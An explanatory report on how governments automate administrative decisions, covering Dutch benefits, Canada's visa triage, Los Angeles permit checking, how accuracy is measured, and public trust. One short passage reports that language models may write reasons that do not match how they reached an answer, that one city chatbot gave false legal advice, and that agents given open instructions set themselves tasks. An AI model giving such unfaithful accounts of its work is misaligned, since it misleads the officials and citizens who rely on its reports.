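# Automated decisions in government: from permits and benefits to adjudication and enforcement

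## Administrative decisions and how governments came to automate them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make all or part of an administrative decision. An administrative decision is a public body's decision about a particular person's or firm's rights, duties, payments or permissions, such as a student grant, a building permit, a tax assessment or a speeding fine. Legal systems have different names for it (an "order" in American law, a *Verwaltungsakt* in German) but share the concept, as Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) note in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*. Its distinguishing feature is its effect on somebody. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, for example, which binds most Canadian federal departments, covers decisions that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests".

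Governments make millions of such decisions, and some have used computers for this work since the 1960s. A Dutch taxpayer who files an ordinary return will most likely receive an assessment that no official has looked at. Some governments now also want software to weigh circumstances, impose penalties or help settle disputes.

### One claimant, from grant to appeal

Nora, an invented claimant, rents a flat and applies for a housing allowance. The law grants the allowance to any tenant whose income falls below a fixed ceiling. The tax office already has a record of her income, and her lease is in a register. Her income is below the ceiling, so the agency grants the allowance. This is a routine decision because it follows from a few checkable facts under a fixed rule, and two competent officials with the same file ought to reach the same answer.

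A year later the agency compares its records with bank data, finds deposits that Nora's wages do not explain, and opens a review. Opening the review can count as an administrative decision, even though she has lost nothing yet. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes launching an investigation into a person's conduct among its examples.

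Nora explains that the money came from her sister. The law allows the agency to reduce an allowance "where reasonable" if a claimant has other regular support, so an official has to decide whether the sister's help is regular support and, if so, how much to cut the allowance, if at all. This legal room to choose between outcomes or weigh circumstances is called discretion. The official cuts the allowance by half.

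The agency then works out that it overpaid Nora for twelve months. It demands the money back, adds a penalty and starts to deduct both from her wages. This is enforcement, which means detecting breaches and imposing consequences such as debts, sanctions, fines or seizures. The state is now taking something Nora already has, and the law generally requires it to give her due process first, chiefly notice, reasons and a fair hearing.

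She appeals. A tribunal hears the sister, reads the bank statements, and decides whether the deposits were gifts or loans and whether a loan counts as support under the statute. It then writes down its reasons. Deciding a contested case in this way, by finding facts, applying law and giving reasons, is called adjudication.

American lawyers use that last word much more widely. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on how federal agencies act, calls any process that ends in an agency "order" an adjudication, including licensing. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, usually prefers a narrower meaning, according to its *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024), a draft from its chair's office. There, an adjudication is a decision that resolves "a claim or dispute", which still covers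 Nora's first application. On the American usage, then, software has been adjudicating for decades, and the word doesn't distinguish the tribunal's job from the job of granting the allowance. We can ask whether the two jobs are alike only if "adjudication" means deciding contested cases.

### Three kinds of software

Much writing on government "AI" does not specify which kind of system it is about. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into five classes by what each makes possible for officials and citizens. Three broader kinds are enough to follow most arguments about wider authority.

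Fixed-rule software applies rules that people wrote. It takes the fields of a form or database, such as income, rent and household size, and returns the result the rules dictate, such as "eligible, 212 a month". Public-benefit platforms in Florida, Texas and California work like this, and according to Rystrøm and colleagues, their failures came mostly from wrongly coded rules. Anyone can in principle read such rules, but they become harder to follow as they accumulate. When researchers examined the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, both old and much amended, not even IT experts could isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

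Instead of writing a rule, developers can give a program old files with known outcomes and have it find the patterns that went with each outcome. The resulting model takes the same sort of fields from a new case and produces a score, a probability or a category. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a family's data to rate the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, so an expert can inspect the weights. More complex models, such as deep neural networks, may predict better but are harder to inspect, which makes it hard to tell a person why she got her score. With either kind of model, the output is a prediction based on files that resemble Nora's, and it does not establish what she did. Somebody still has to choose the score that triggers action in her case.

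Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take text as input and produce text in response. Companies train them on huge general collections of writing, and an agency then directs them with written instructions. Such a model can read Nora's letter about her sister, the bank statements and the statute, and produce a summary, a proposed decision or a page of reasons. The other two kinds of software cannot use the letter until somebody has turned it into data. This difference is a large part of why people now discuss using software for discretionary and disputed cases. However, the reasons a model writes may not match the process that produced its answer, even when they are fluent. A generally capable model can also get local rules wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on an outside company's model, wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers'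 tips.

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so it can open files, query databases and take many steps without a new instruction for each.

### From the counter to the screen to the system

The standard account of how officials stopped handling individual cases is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which concerns fixed-rule software. It traces two Dutch operations, student grants and traffic fines, through three stages. Its starting point is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrat", an official who deals directly with citizens and ends up making policy as well as carrying it out, because no set of rules settles every case.

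The early student-grant office fits Lipsky's description. Officials knew their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store data and print decisions. But automating one step creates pressure to standardise the step before it. A template letter requires a fixed list of outcomes, which requires a standard method of assessment, which in turn requires standard data. By the early 1980s this was a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which the officer mostly accepted or rejected whatever the computer proposed. A 1986 statute confirmed the arrangement by specifying the assessment in great detail. Staff typed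 in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. From around 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and typists' jobs began to disappear too. In the "system-level" bureaucracy that was emerging, nobody handles ordinary cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the systems, manage production, answer questions and deal with objections.

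Until 1990, the Netherlands handled speeding under criminal law, and a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each in turn ask why the driver was speeding and whether anyone had been in danger. It then moved these offences into administrative law. A camera now photographs the number plate, and a central agency's computer issues the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine because a road sign had been missing.

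In the speeding case, the legislature first made the driver's excuse legally irrelevant, and a fairly simple program could then handle the cases without having to weigh excuses. Bovens and Zouridis argue more generally that law in if/then form converts easily into code, while law that lists interests for an official to balance does not. They add that large caseloads and centralised agencies also encourage automation, and that computers, once installed, create pressure for more if/then law. Whether a decision is "routine" therefore depends partly on its subject and partly on which considerations lawmakers have removed from it.

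According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion moved to the people who build the systems, who must choose a definition for every vague term. The designers of the student-grant system coded one reading of the travel-expense rules, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A misreading in code affects everyone the rule covers, not just the cases one official handles. Bovens and Zouridis also expected rigidity to create a new kind of arbitrariness, and suggested hardship clauses and public access to the decision trees.

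Not everyone agrees that the discretion moved. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update of the original account, reports a study by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that staff kept room for interpretation and that the computer merely hid it. This seems right where people still enter the data, since whoever decides that a deposit is "income" has often decided the case. The objection is weaker where the data come from another computer.

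Governments increasingly let software make administrative decisions on its own. Zouridis and colleagues found that it made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. It also decides about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year. The tax decision fixes a person's official income, which other agencies then use for their own means-tested schemes, so a mistake in it can affect those schemes too. In Denmark, Roehl and Crompvoets studied four policy areas. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70–80% of decisions alone and passed cases that were complex or lacked data to officials. In the fourth, getting people back to work after long illness, officials handled every case.

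Language-model agents do not fit the three stages well. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Read and Ignore* that earlier automation moved discretion into the design of systems, while an agent told to "have a look at the proposals" exercises discretion itself in each case, as the old counter official did. They tested ten models, all well behind the best available at the end of 2026, on mock public-service files. When given only an open-ended instruction, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7%. When explicitly asked for a summary of the files, 86% produced something, but only half read the records first. Newer models may well do better, but the point about discretion does not depend on these percentages. Neither an official nor, in any detail, a designer chooses what the agent does with a particular file.

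### What a good record might show

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories", their term for agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They explicitly excluded teachers, health workers and judges. Their account explains how software took over routine work, but it gives no particular reason to expect the same in a tribunal.

A system that has decided millions of routine cases with few complaints has a longer record than any official could build up, so it is easy to see why governments are tempted to extend automation to adjudication and enforcement. But that record covers only cases with complete data and a clear rule, because the system passed the others to people. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the record shows about the system's fitness for those tasks.

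The answer may differ from one extension to the next, so it helps to separate them.

| Step | What the software does | In Nora's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Sorts cases, so that some go through quickly and others go to an official | Flags her file because of the deposits |
| Recommendation | Gives an official a score, a summary or a proposed outcome | Proposes halving the allowance |
| Automatic approval | Grants what the person asked for, with no official in the case | Grants the allowance from tax and lease records |
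| Automatic refusal | Turns the person down, with no official in the case | Rejects her because recorded income is over the ceiling |
| Discretion | Chooses between lawful outcomes or weighs circumstances | Decides whether a sister's help is regular support |
| Sanction | Imposes a debt, fine or other penalty | Issues the repayment demand and deducts from her wages |
| Dispute | Finds contested facts, applies the law and gives reasons | Decides whether the deposits were loans |

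Canada treats triage and recommendation as partial automation whenever the software assists or replaces judgement, even though an official still signs the decision. The Government of Canada guide extends this to a summary that an officer reads before deciding on eligibility. Dutch research cited by Bovens and Zouridis gives some reason for this caution. Most errors arose where an expert system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis wondered whether this "screen-level" arrangement might be worse than leaving decisions either to officials or to software.

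The same code can approve or refuse an application, but a wrong approval costs the treasury money, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may never find out what went wrong. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) discusses a hypothetical based on a real Dutch case, in which a restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus. The platform tells her she is ineligible, without giving reasons or letting her correct the form. Conticelli compares this with an application for a kiosk licence, where the authority has to weigh the needs of the neighbourhood and an AI program supplies only an opinion. The bonus decision is more automated, but the licence decision involves more judgement, so it is not obvious which applicant has more to worry about.

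This makes it hard to rank automated decisions on a single scale. Roehl (2022), in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, distinguishes six types, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions, by how much authority the system has. The steps in the table also reflect the kind of decision being made, and governments don't have to go through them in order. For example, Dutch speeding fines became automatic in 1990 without software ever having exercised discretion.

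## How a routine permit or benefit decision is automated

When the agency granted Nora's housing allowance, its software completed several smaller steps before it compared her income with a ceiling. An error in any of those steps can make the decision wrong, even if the comparison is correct.

Nora starts with an online form that offers a fixed set of answers. Suppose she sleeps at her mother's for half of each week, and the form offers only "lives alone" and "lives with others". On a paper form she could have written a note in the margin, but here she has to choose an answer that is partly false, and every later step will treat it as fact.

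The software then checks her identity and looks her up in the tax and lease registers. It may miss her because she changed her surname, or retrieve the record of another woman with the same name. Even her own record may be the wrong one to use. If the decision legally depends on what she earns now and the tax office holds last year's figure, the agency may refuse her because of a job she has since lost. The tax office made no mistake, since it collected the figure to tax her.

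The agency next needs a rule or a model to make the decision. Programmers can mistranslate a statute when they turn it into code, as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system did with travel expenses. Even a faithful translation can cause trouble. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which doesn't mention sex but may shut out women on maternity leave. A model trained on past decisions needs no such translation, but it reproduces the habits, including the bad ones, of the officials who made them.

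The software must then act on the result by granting the application, refusing it, or passing the file to an official. Much depends on how the designers chose to handle missing data, which the statute may well not cover. If the register holds no lease for Nora, the software could treat the blank as "no lease" and refuse her, or it could hold the file and write to her.

Nora learns the result from a letter, usually built from a template. If it says only that her income is too high, she can't tell that the agency used last year's figure. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies Reddit discussions among people applying for Canadian visas. In one post, a friend asks about a traveller who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The traveller had reported C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter called his finances insufficient without saying how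 much he needed.

Finally, the agency stores a record. Without the data, the version of the rules and the result, nobody can later work out why Nora lost, but agencies don't always keep all three. In a 2021 Canadian pilot on spousal sponsorship, software wrote reports for officers to use in judging eligibility, and the immigration department deleted the reports after use, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. Developers may also train the next model on stored decisions, so an uncorrected mistake can affect later decisions.

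### Canada's visitor visas

A person who needs a visa to visit Canada has to pass an eligibility test and an admissibility test. Eligibility covers the requirements of the visa, including whether she will leave when her permitted stay ends. Admissibility covers security, crime, health and similar matters. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has automated part of the eligibility test since 2018. It began with online applications from China and India and added those from the rest of the world in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for its minister.

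Whether an applicant will go home can hardly be checked with a fixed rule. IRCC got around this by looking for applicants whom an officer would almost certainly approve and automating only their cases.

The software applies two sets of rules in turn. Officers wrote the first set, which picks out files that need human review straight away, such as one with signs of criminality or one for a child who is travelling alone and needs a consent letter. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes these rules based on interviews with officials.

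The second set comes from machine learning. Meurrens Law, working from released government documents, describes how software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that were reliably associated with one outcome. The result is a decision tree, a chain of either/or questions in which every application follows exactly one path. A hypothetical path might first check whether the applicant has visited Canada in the past ten years, then whether she left on time. If officers approved nearly all past applicants who followed that path, the software approves the eligibility of the next applicant who follows it.

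People can read such a path as an ordinary if-then rule, and IRCC reviews each rule before use. Reviewers from the National Research Council, another government body, suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. A member of the development team told Nalbandian that a black-box model had not performed much better.

The software sorts the files into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest files, such as that of a returning traveller with a good record, and the software approves eligibility for these by itself. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3. An officer also checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. One senior official, a Director General, is the decision-maker of record for all the automatic findings, so that a person answers for them.

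IRCC lets software make the final approval in a few other programmes, such as the electronic travel authorisation that visitors from visa-exempt countries need. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, all of these programmes use only rules written by officers. IRCC does not use rules learned from data for any step beyond eligibility.

IRCC has published one measure of speed. In IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), officials told a parliamentary committee that the system made eligibility assessment 87% faster for non-complex files. That is a large gain, but it covers only one stage of processing these files, not the applicant's total wait.

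Experienced officers vetted the rules before launch, but the officers who decide cases don't see them. Das and colleagues found this in the system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian departments must complete for such systems. The deciding officers are also told nothing about the system's analysis of a file. This is meant to keep the software from swaying their judgement.

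This insulation is probably incomplete, since an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided can guess that the software did not approve it.

IRCC evidently expects officers to guess that the software did not approve the files they receive, because it trains them not to refuse a file solely for lacking automatic approval. That guess is sometimes wrong. As a daily quality check, IRCC sends officers 10% of Tier 1 files with eligibility left undecided, so they also see some files that the software approved.

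### The slower queue

Software that automates only favourable findings can be fairly crude without refusing deserving applicants. If it wrongly finds an applicant eligible, she has no reason to complain, and an officer may still catch the error. If it fails to approve someone who is eligible, she waits for an officer, as everybody did before 2018.

However, the queue she joins has changed. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 applications, officers would refuse 200 if they read them all, but the software approves the easier half.

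| | All files | Approved by software | Left for officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Officers would refuse | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Share refused | 20% | 1% | 39% |

An officer who used to refuse one file in five now refuses about two in five, even though no application has become weaker. If officers come to expect refusals, a borderline applicant may do worse than she would have done when easy and hard files were mixed. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed similarly argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file once it carries a high-risk flag. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, the time saved on easy files has not led to much careful reading of hard ones.

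Some people are also much more likely than others to end up in this queue. One route to quick approval is open only to people who have held a Canadian visa in the past ten years, which excludes first-time visitors. And if officers often refused people from some group in the past, the software will find few paths on which nearly everyone in that group succeeded, so even the group's strongest applicants may have to wait. This worry has some basis. In 2022 a Canadian parliamentary committee examined study permits, for which the approval rate of French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Study permits are a separate programme, and New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes. Any unevenness would show up first in waiting times, where people are less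 likely to look for it.

IRCC's impact assessment rates the effect on applicants' rights as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. Das and colleagues contrast this with applicants' accounts of waiting. One had a time-sensitive job offer. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her by November, after an earlier refusal. Others watched the posted processing time climb from around 210 days to over 390. The triage system may not have caused any of these delays, and it may have shortened some by freeing officers' time. But for someone with a deadline, a long enough delay has much the same effect as a refusal, as when a visa arrives after the birth or a housing allowance arrives after an eviction.

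She also can't contest the refusal. According to Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a role.

Since 2023, IRCC has also used a separate tool that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of misuse, such as forged documents. Staff use those patterns to select applications for extra verification. The department doesn't pass the tool's output directly to the deciding officers, but an applicant can still face extra checks because her file resembles other people's confirmed cases of misuse.

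### Checking building plans in Los Angeles

A building permit looks better suited to automation, since much of a building code consists of measurements. In July 2025, LA County launched a pilot of eCheck, a plan checker made by Archistar, for people rebuilding houses after the Eaton and Palisades fires (LA County, 2025). The county now calls it PreCheck.

An owner finds her lot on a map, answers some questions and uploads her drawings as a PDF. The software extracts the drawings and checks them clause by clause. To check whether a bedroom has a large enough window, for example, it finds the room on the floor plan and the matching window on the drawing of the outside wall. She gets a report of passes and failures and attaches it to her application, which county staff still review. The software can also check room sizes, stairways and smoke alarms. It can't yet check structural plans and calculations,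 energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), a set of workshop slides.

Even the measurements used in a check can be estimates. A "like-for-like" rebuild may exceed the old house's height by no more than 10%, but the old house has burned down, and many of the original designs were drawn by hand. Where a lot has no permit history, reviewers use a height from digital mapping data, according to Gordon, writing on Archistar's own website. If that height is a metre too low, the software could reject a lawful design even though it applies the 10% rule correctly.

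Measured review times and error rates for the Los Angeles tool do not appear to be public. The county's dashboard counts LA County users and submitted plans. The workshop slides include a question about how staff check the program's accuracy, but give no error rate. In its part of the same slides, Archistar makes the sales claim that its product could cut permitting from 12 months to one or two, or make it instant where a city allows full automatic approval.

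A fall in rebuilding permit times would be hard to attribute to any one change. The City of Los Angeles has a separate pilot that lets owners of some burned houses skip plan check and have an inspection after construction, as Fox-Sowell reported for StateScoop.

Other cities have published more numbers, but few are results. Denver accepted about 37% of applications on first submission before using CivCheck, a rival tool, and hopes to reach 80% with it, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026). In Louisville, a mayor's spokesman said early testing could cut "avoidable" resubmissions by half or more, according to Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. Supporters of CivCheck credit it with cutting residential review times by 70%, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *How the AI tool required for residential permits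 works* (2026).

Even a real rise in first-round acceptances would be hard to interpret, because the drawings might have improved, or reviewers might be trusting the report and looking less closely.

In Los Angeles, an owner who gets a wrong "fail" loses some time, but she can still submit her plans and argue with a planner. Since September 2026, Honolulu has required applicants for residential permits to use CivCheck. If a city went further and accepted only plans that had passed, a wrong "fail" would effectively be a refusal, and the owner would have no official decision to appeal.

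### What an accuracy figure measures

Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that a new permit tool is 87% accurate at finding completeness issues and 92% accurate at assessing design compliance. The 87% could mean that the tool found 87 of every 100 missing items, or that 87 of every 100 items it flagged were missing. A tool could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The 92% could be the rate for a single check or for a whole plan. If it is for a single check, and a plan needs ten checks whose errors are independent, the tool would assess only about 43% of plans without a mistake.

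An agency also has to choose who decides what the right answer was. The options are usually its own officials, the courts, or someone who reexamines the law and the facts.

IRCC compares its software's decisions with those of its officers. Each day, officers decide the 10% sample of Tier 1 files without knowing that the software has already approved them. From the launch in 2018 to February 2020, the officers and the software agreed 99% of the time, according to Nalbandian. The blind design is a strength because officers who knew the software's answer might have gone along with it.

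But the sample contains only files that the software approved, so it can't show how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 should have been in Tier 1, which is the error that hurts applicants. The approved files are also the easy cases. If officers would approve 99% of these applicants anyway, a program that approved all of them without reading their files would also score 99%. And because the software was trained on officers' past decisions, it will tend to repeat any prejudice or misreading of the law that officers share, and the score will stay high.

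The standards officials apply can also change. IRCC (2025) told its incoming minister that in 2024 it had updated its guidance to officers and changed its risk triage, and that visa refusals had risen. Officers might have refused an applicant in autumn whom they would have approved in spring. If a model keeps approving such applicants, its measured accuracy can fall even though the model is no worse. Retraining it on the new decisions would raise its measured accuracy again, whether or not those decisions were better.

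An agency can measure its accuracy by how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Only 100 people go to court, and 40 win. The agency can truthfully report that 99.6% of its refusals stood, even though 10% were wrong.

Appeal rates can easily be low for reasons other than satisfaction. For many refused visa applicants in Canada, the main way to challenge the decision is judicial review in the Federal Court, which is costly. CILA (2025), an association of immigration lawyers, asked IRCC to correct common administrative errors itself so that applicants would not have to report them repeatedly or go to court. People who never learn what went wrong are unlikely to appeal, and nobody appeals a mistaken approval. Canadian courts on judicial review generally ask whether a decision was reasonable, so a refusal can stand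 even if a different decision would have been better.

The third method is an audit against the law. Auditors draw a random sample of all decisions, including refusals, and work out from scratch what each person was entitled to. This comes closest to what most people mean by accuracy, but it costs the most because people have to assess each sampled case themselves.

An audit can still make a system look more accurate than it is. Auditors who only compare the output with the program's specification will find no errors if the specification misreads the statute and the program follows it. If they check decisions against the statute but rely on the same tax record, they will repeat the mistake about Nora's lost job. To find out whether the agency was right about her, they would probably have to ask her what she earns. A single average error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one small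 group, such as the women on maternity leave, and a sample of decisions leaves out anyone who gave up halfway through the form.

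## Whether public trust in routine systems carries over to weightier decisions

Few claimants see an audit of the software that handles their cases. Nora, for example, knows only that she applied for a housing allowance and that the right amount arrived a few days later. If the agency now wants software to issue repayment demands and penalties, it may hope that good experiences like hers have made people willing to accept this, but accuracy figures don't measure that willingness.

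### Four attitudes called "trust"

Surveys use the word "trust" for several attitudes, and Nora could hold any combination of them.

| Attitude | What a survey might ask Nora |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in a system | Will the software work out your allowance correctly? |
| Trust in the government using it | Does the government act in your interest? |
| Acceptance of one decision | Was it right to cut your allowance by half? |
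| Support for wider use | Should software also decide penalties? |

A benefit claimant might trust the software to add up her income and still think the ministry is trying to save money at her expense. She might accept a cut to her benefits because an official explained it to her, yet still oppose automated penalties. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use terms such as attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared an average of over 100 times per paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it.

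Lünich and Kieslich's *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,602 Germans during the pandemic. Those with more general trust in automated systems were more likely to see software as a workable way to distribute scarce vaccine. Each respondent also read about a decision, made by either people or software, to give priority to either teachers or prisoners. Respondents thought the decision less legitimate when it favoured a group they didn't prefer, and trusting the decision-maker, whether human or automated, did not soften this reaction.

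This is a problem for an agency that hopes to rely on its record. Most of the goodwill from a routine system probably comes from people who got what they asked for, while nearly everyone who receives a penalty is unhappy about it. Nora's trust in the agency's arithmetic may not help the agency much when it starts deducting money from her wages.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a reason why trust in routine systems might not carry over. He argues that people don't accept authority as rightful just because it performs well. They also ask who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons, and whether they can challenge the result. His main example is social media, which made it far easier for people to reach an audience but still led to a long conflict over why a few companies should set the rules for speech. The comparison is imperfect because a benefits agency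 acts under a statute and those companies had nothing similar. But even if a statute authorises software to grant allowances, people may not think it rightful for software to punish them.

### How trust could spread

When trust in one thing extends to a related thing, researchers call it "trust transfer". Nora's trust might extend to automated penalties because her own experience was good, she respects the agency, she is used to automated letters, or she has never heard of the software failing.

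Personal experience seems the most natural way for trust in routine systems to carry over to weightier decisions, but an American experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In February 2023, researchers hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked whether they would support software replacing officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing street lights. A few days later, the researchers told each worker that either an algorithm or a named staff member had picked them for a $3 job or had turned them down and given them a $1 job instead. The assignments were actually random. Four to seven days after the work, what looked like a different employer asked the workers the policy questions again.

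About 1,500 people completed all three stages. Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on their views on policy, whether it gave them the better job or turned them down for it. They did notice the algorithm, since those who worked under it were less satisfied and put in less effort. One encounter with a private employer is a weak test of how years of dealing with a benefits agency might affect people's views. Still, these workers don't seem to have treated one automated decision as evidence about others.

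The jobs involved rating short comments, and some workers got expert comments about the benefits of AI. These workers became more supportive of using it in government, including those who had started out sceptical. For example, they were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. But the comments had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders, where support had been lowest from the start. Hearing that AI handles permits well may also do little to change views on such decisions.

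The kind of task may also affect how much credit the software gets. In lab experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they read too much into AI's successes at hard tasks and its failures at easy ones. These experiments weren't about government, but if the pattern holds there, an agency's software might gain little trust from years of correctly comparing incomes with a ceiling, which people find easy, and could lose a lot of trust after one silly mistake.

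An agency's reputation could matter more than its software. Biały and colleagues report that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. If so, a respected tax office might be able to automate penalties without much protest even if its routine software were mediocre. Researchers who survey the public could easily misread trust in the office as trust based on how well the software works.

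Habit is harder to study. A Dutch taxpayer who has received automated assessments for years may give a new kind of automated letter little thought because she is used to such letters, even if she doesn't trust the system that produces them. A demand for money could quickly change her attitude.

A lack of visible failures is an even weaker basis for trust, because even common failures can go unnoticed. Canadian visa applicants, for example, can hardly blame the software for a delay if they can't tell whether triage caused it.

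### When a failure becomes public

Once people learn that one system has failed, they generalise quite widely to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, Americans read a news story, adapted from a real one, about miscalculated benefits in Britain. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for the state of Arkansas was to get Social Security payments wrong, and the second group rated the same for a person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. The British and Arkansas systems had different designers and ran different programmes.

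Longoni and colleagues suggest that the gap between algorithm and person arises because people see algorithms as much more alike than human officials. When the researchers told participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common, the gap nearly disappeared. Technical knowledge didn't seem to reduce it. The gap was just as large among people who worked or had trained in technology, and it was no smaller among participants who did well on a quiz about AI.

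The gap also disappeared when participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. They rated the risk of error at 4.30 for this arrangement and 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. Participants had no evidence that this person would catch mistakes, so a government could probably give people much of the same reassurance with a reviewer who rarely overrules the algorithm.

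Failures may also keep people from claiming what they are owed. In an experiment on disability benefits, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about the algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply if they needed the money.

Longoni and colleagues compared reactions to failures but did not test successes. If people think algorithms are all alike, one system's success might also improve expectations of others. But news outlets rarely report that allowances were correct, so people hear about successes much less often than failures. An agency that relies on its good reputation therefore takes a risk, because another government's mistake could damage that reputation.

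### A British experiment on tax, welfare and bail

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to test reactions to both routine and weightier uses. Each person read three short texts, in random order, asking them to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions.

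In one version, human officials did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another, AI made the process faster and more consistent. The other three versions began with this same favourable text and added a paragraph about a problem:

- **Dependency:** the state could no longer manage without the AI, because too few people with the necessary expertise remained.
- **Contestability:** people who objected to a decision found it very hard to get a human to reconsider it.
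- **Assessability:** outsiders could not find out how the AI reached its results, because the developer kept this secret.

After each text, respondents rated two statements about trust in government and two about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI, or the same amount. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 across the three topics.

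| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description raised trust in government by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. When the description listed the same benefits but also mentioned any one of the three problems, trust fell below its level under human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a problem wanted less AI.

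It is hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to AI itself. In the texts, human officials often took four to six weeks to process a standard welfare application, while the AI needed only days. One of the two trust statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a faster service would probably raise the score whoever provided it. No version described a fast, well-run human office, or human officials who were secretive or impossible to challenge, though people would presumably dislike such officials too.

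The problem texts also did much more than point out a risk. The tax text on contestability described an office where staff approved most AI decisions without review, and called the result "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A milder text would probably have had a smaller effect.

Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as robust across all three topics. Their results for each topic mostly support this, but welfare is a partial exception. In the welfare case, the favourable text raised the feeling of lost control by only 0.23 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drops in trust after reading about dependency and contestability were also small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps people tolerate more from an automated system when the alternative is waiting weeks for money they need.

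### Why success didn't create demand for more

Only 23% of respondents wanted more AI after reading a favourable text about a successful AI system, compared with 45.4% after reading about human officials. If trust spread step by step, the share should have been higher among those who read about the AI system.

Wuttke and colleagues interpret this as demand being met, and the question's wording supports their interpretation. The question was about the "current level" of AI, which was much higher in the favourable AI text than in the text about human officials. Someone who wants software to do only routine checks would answer "more" after reading about human officials and "just right" after reading the AI text, without having changed her mind.

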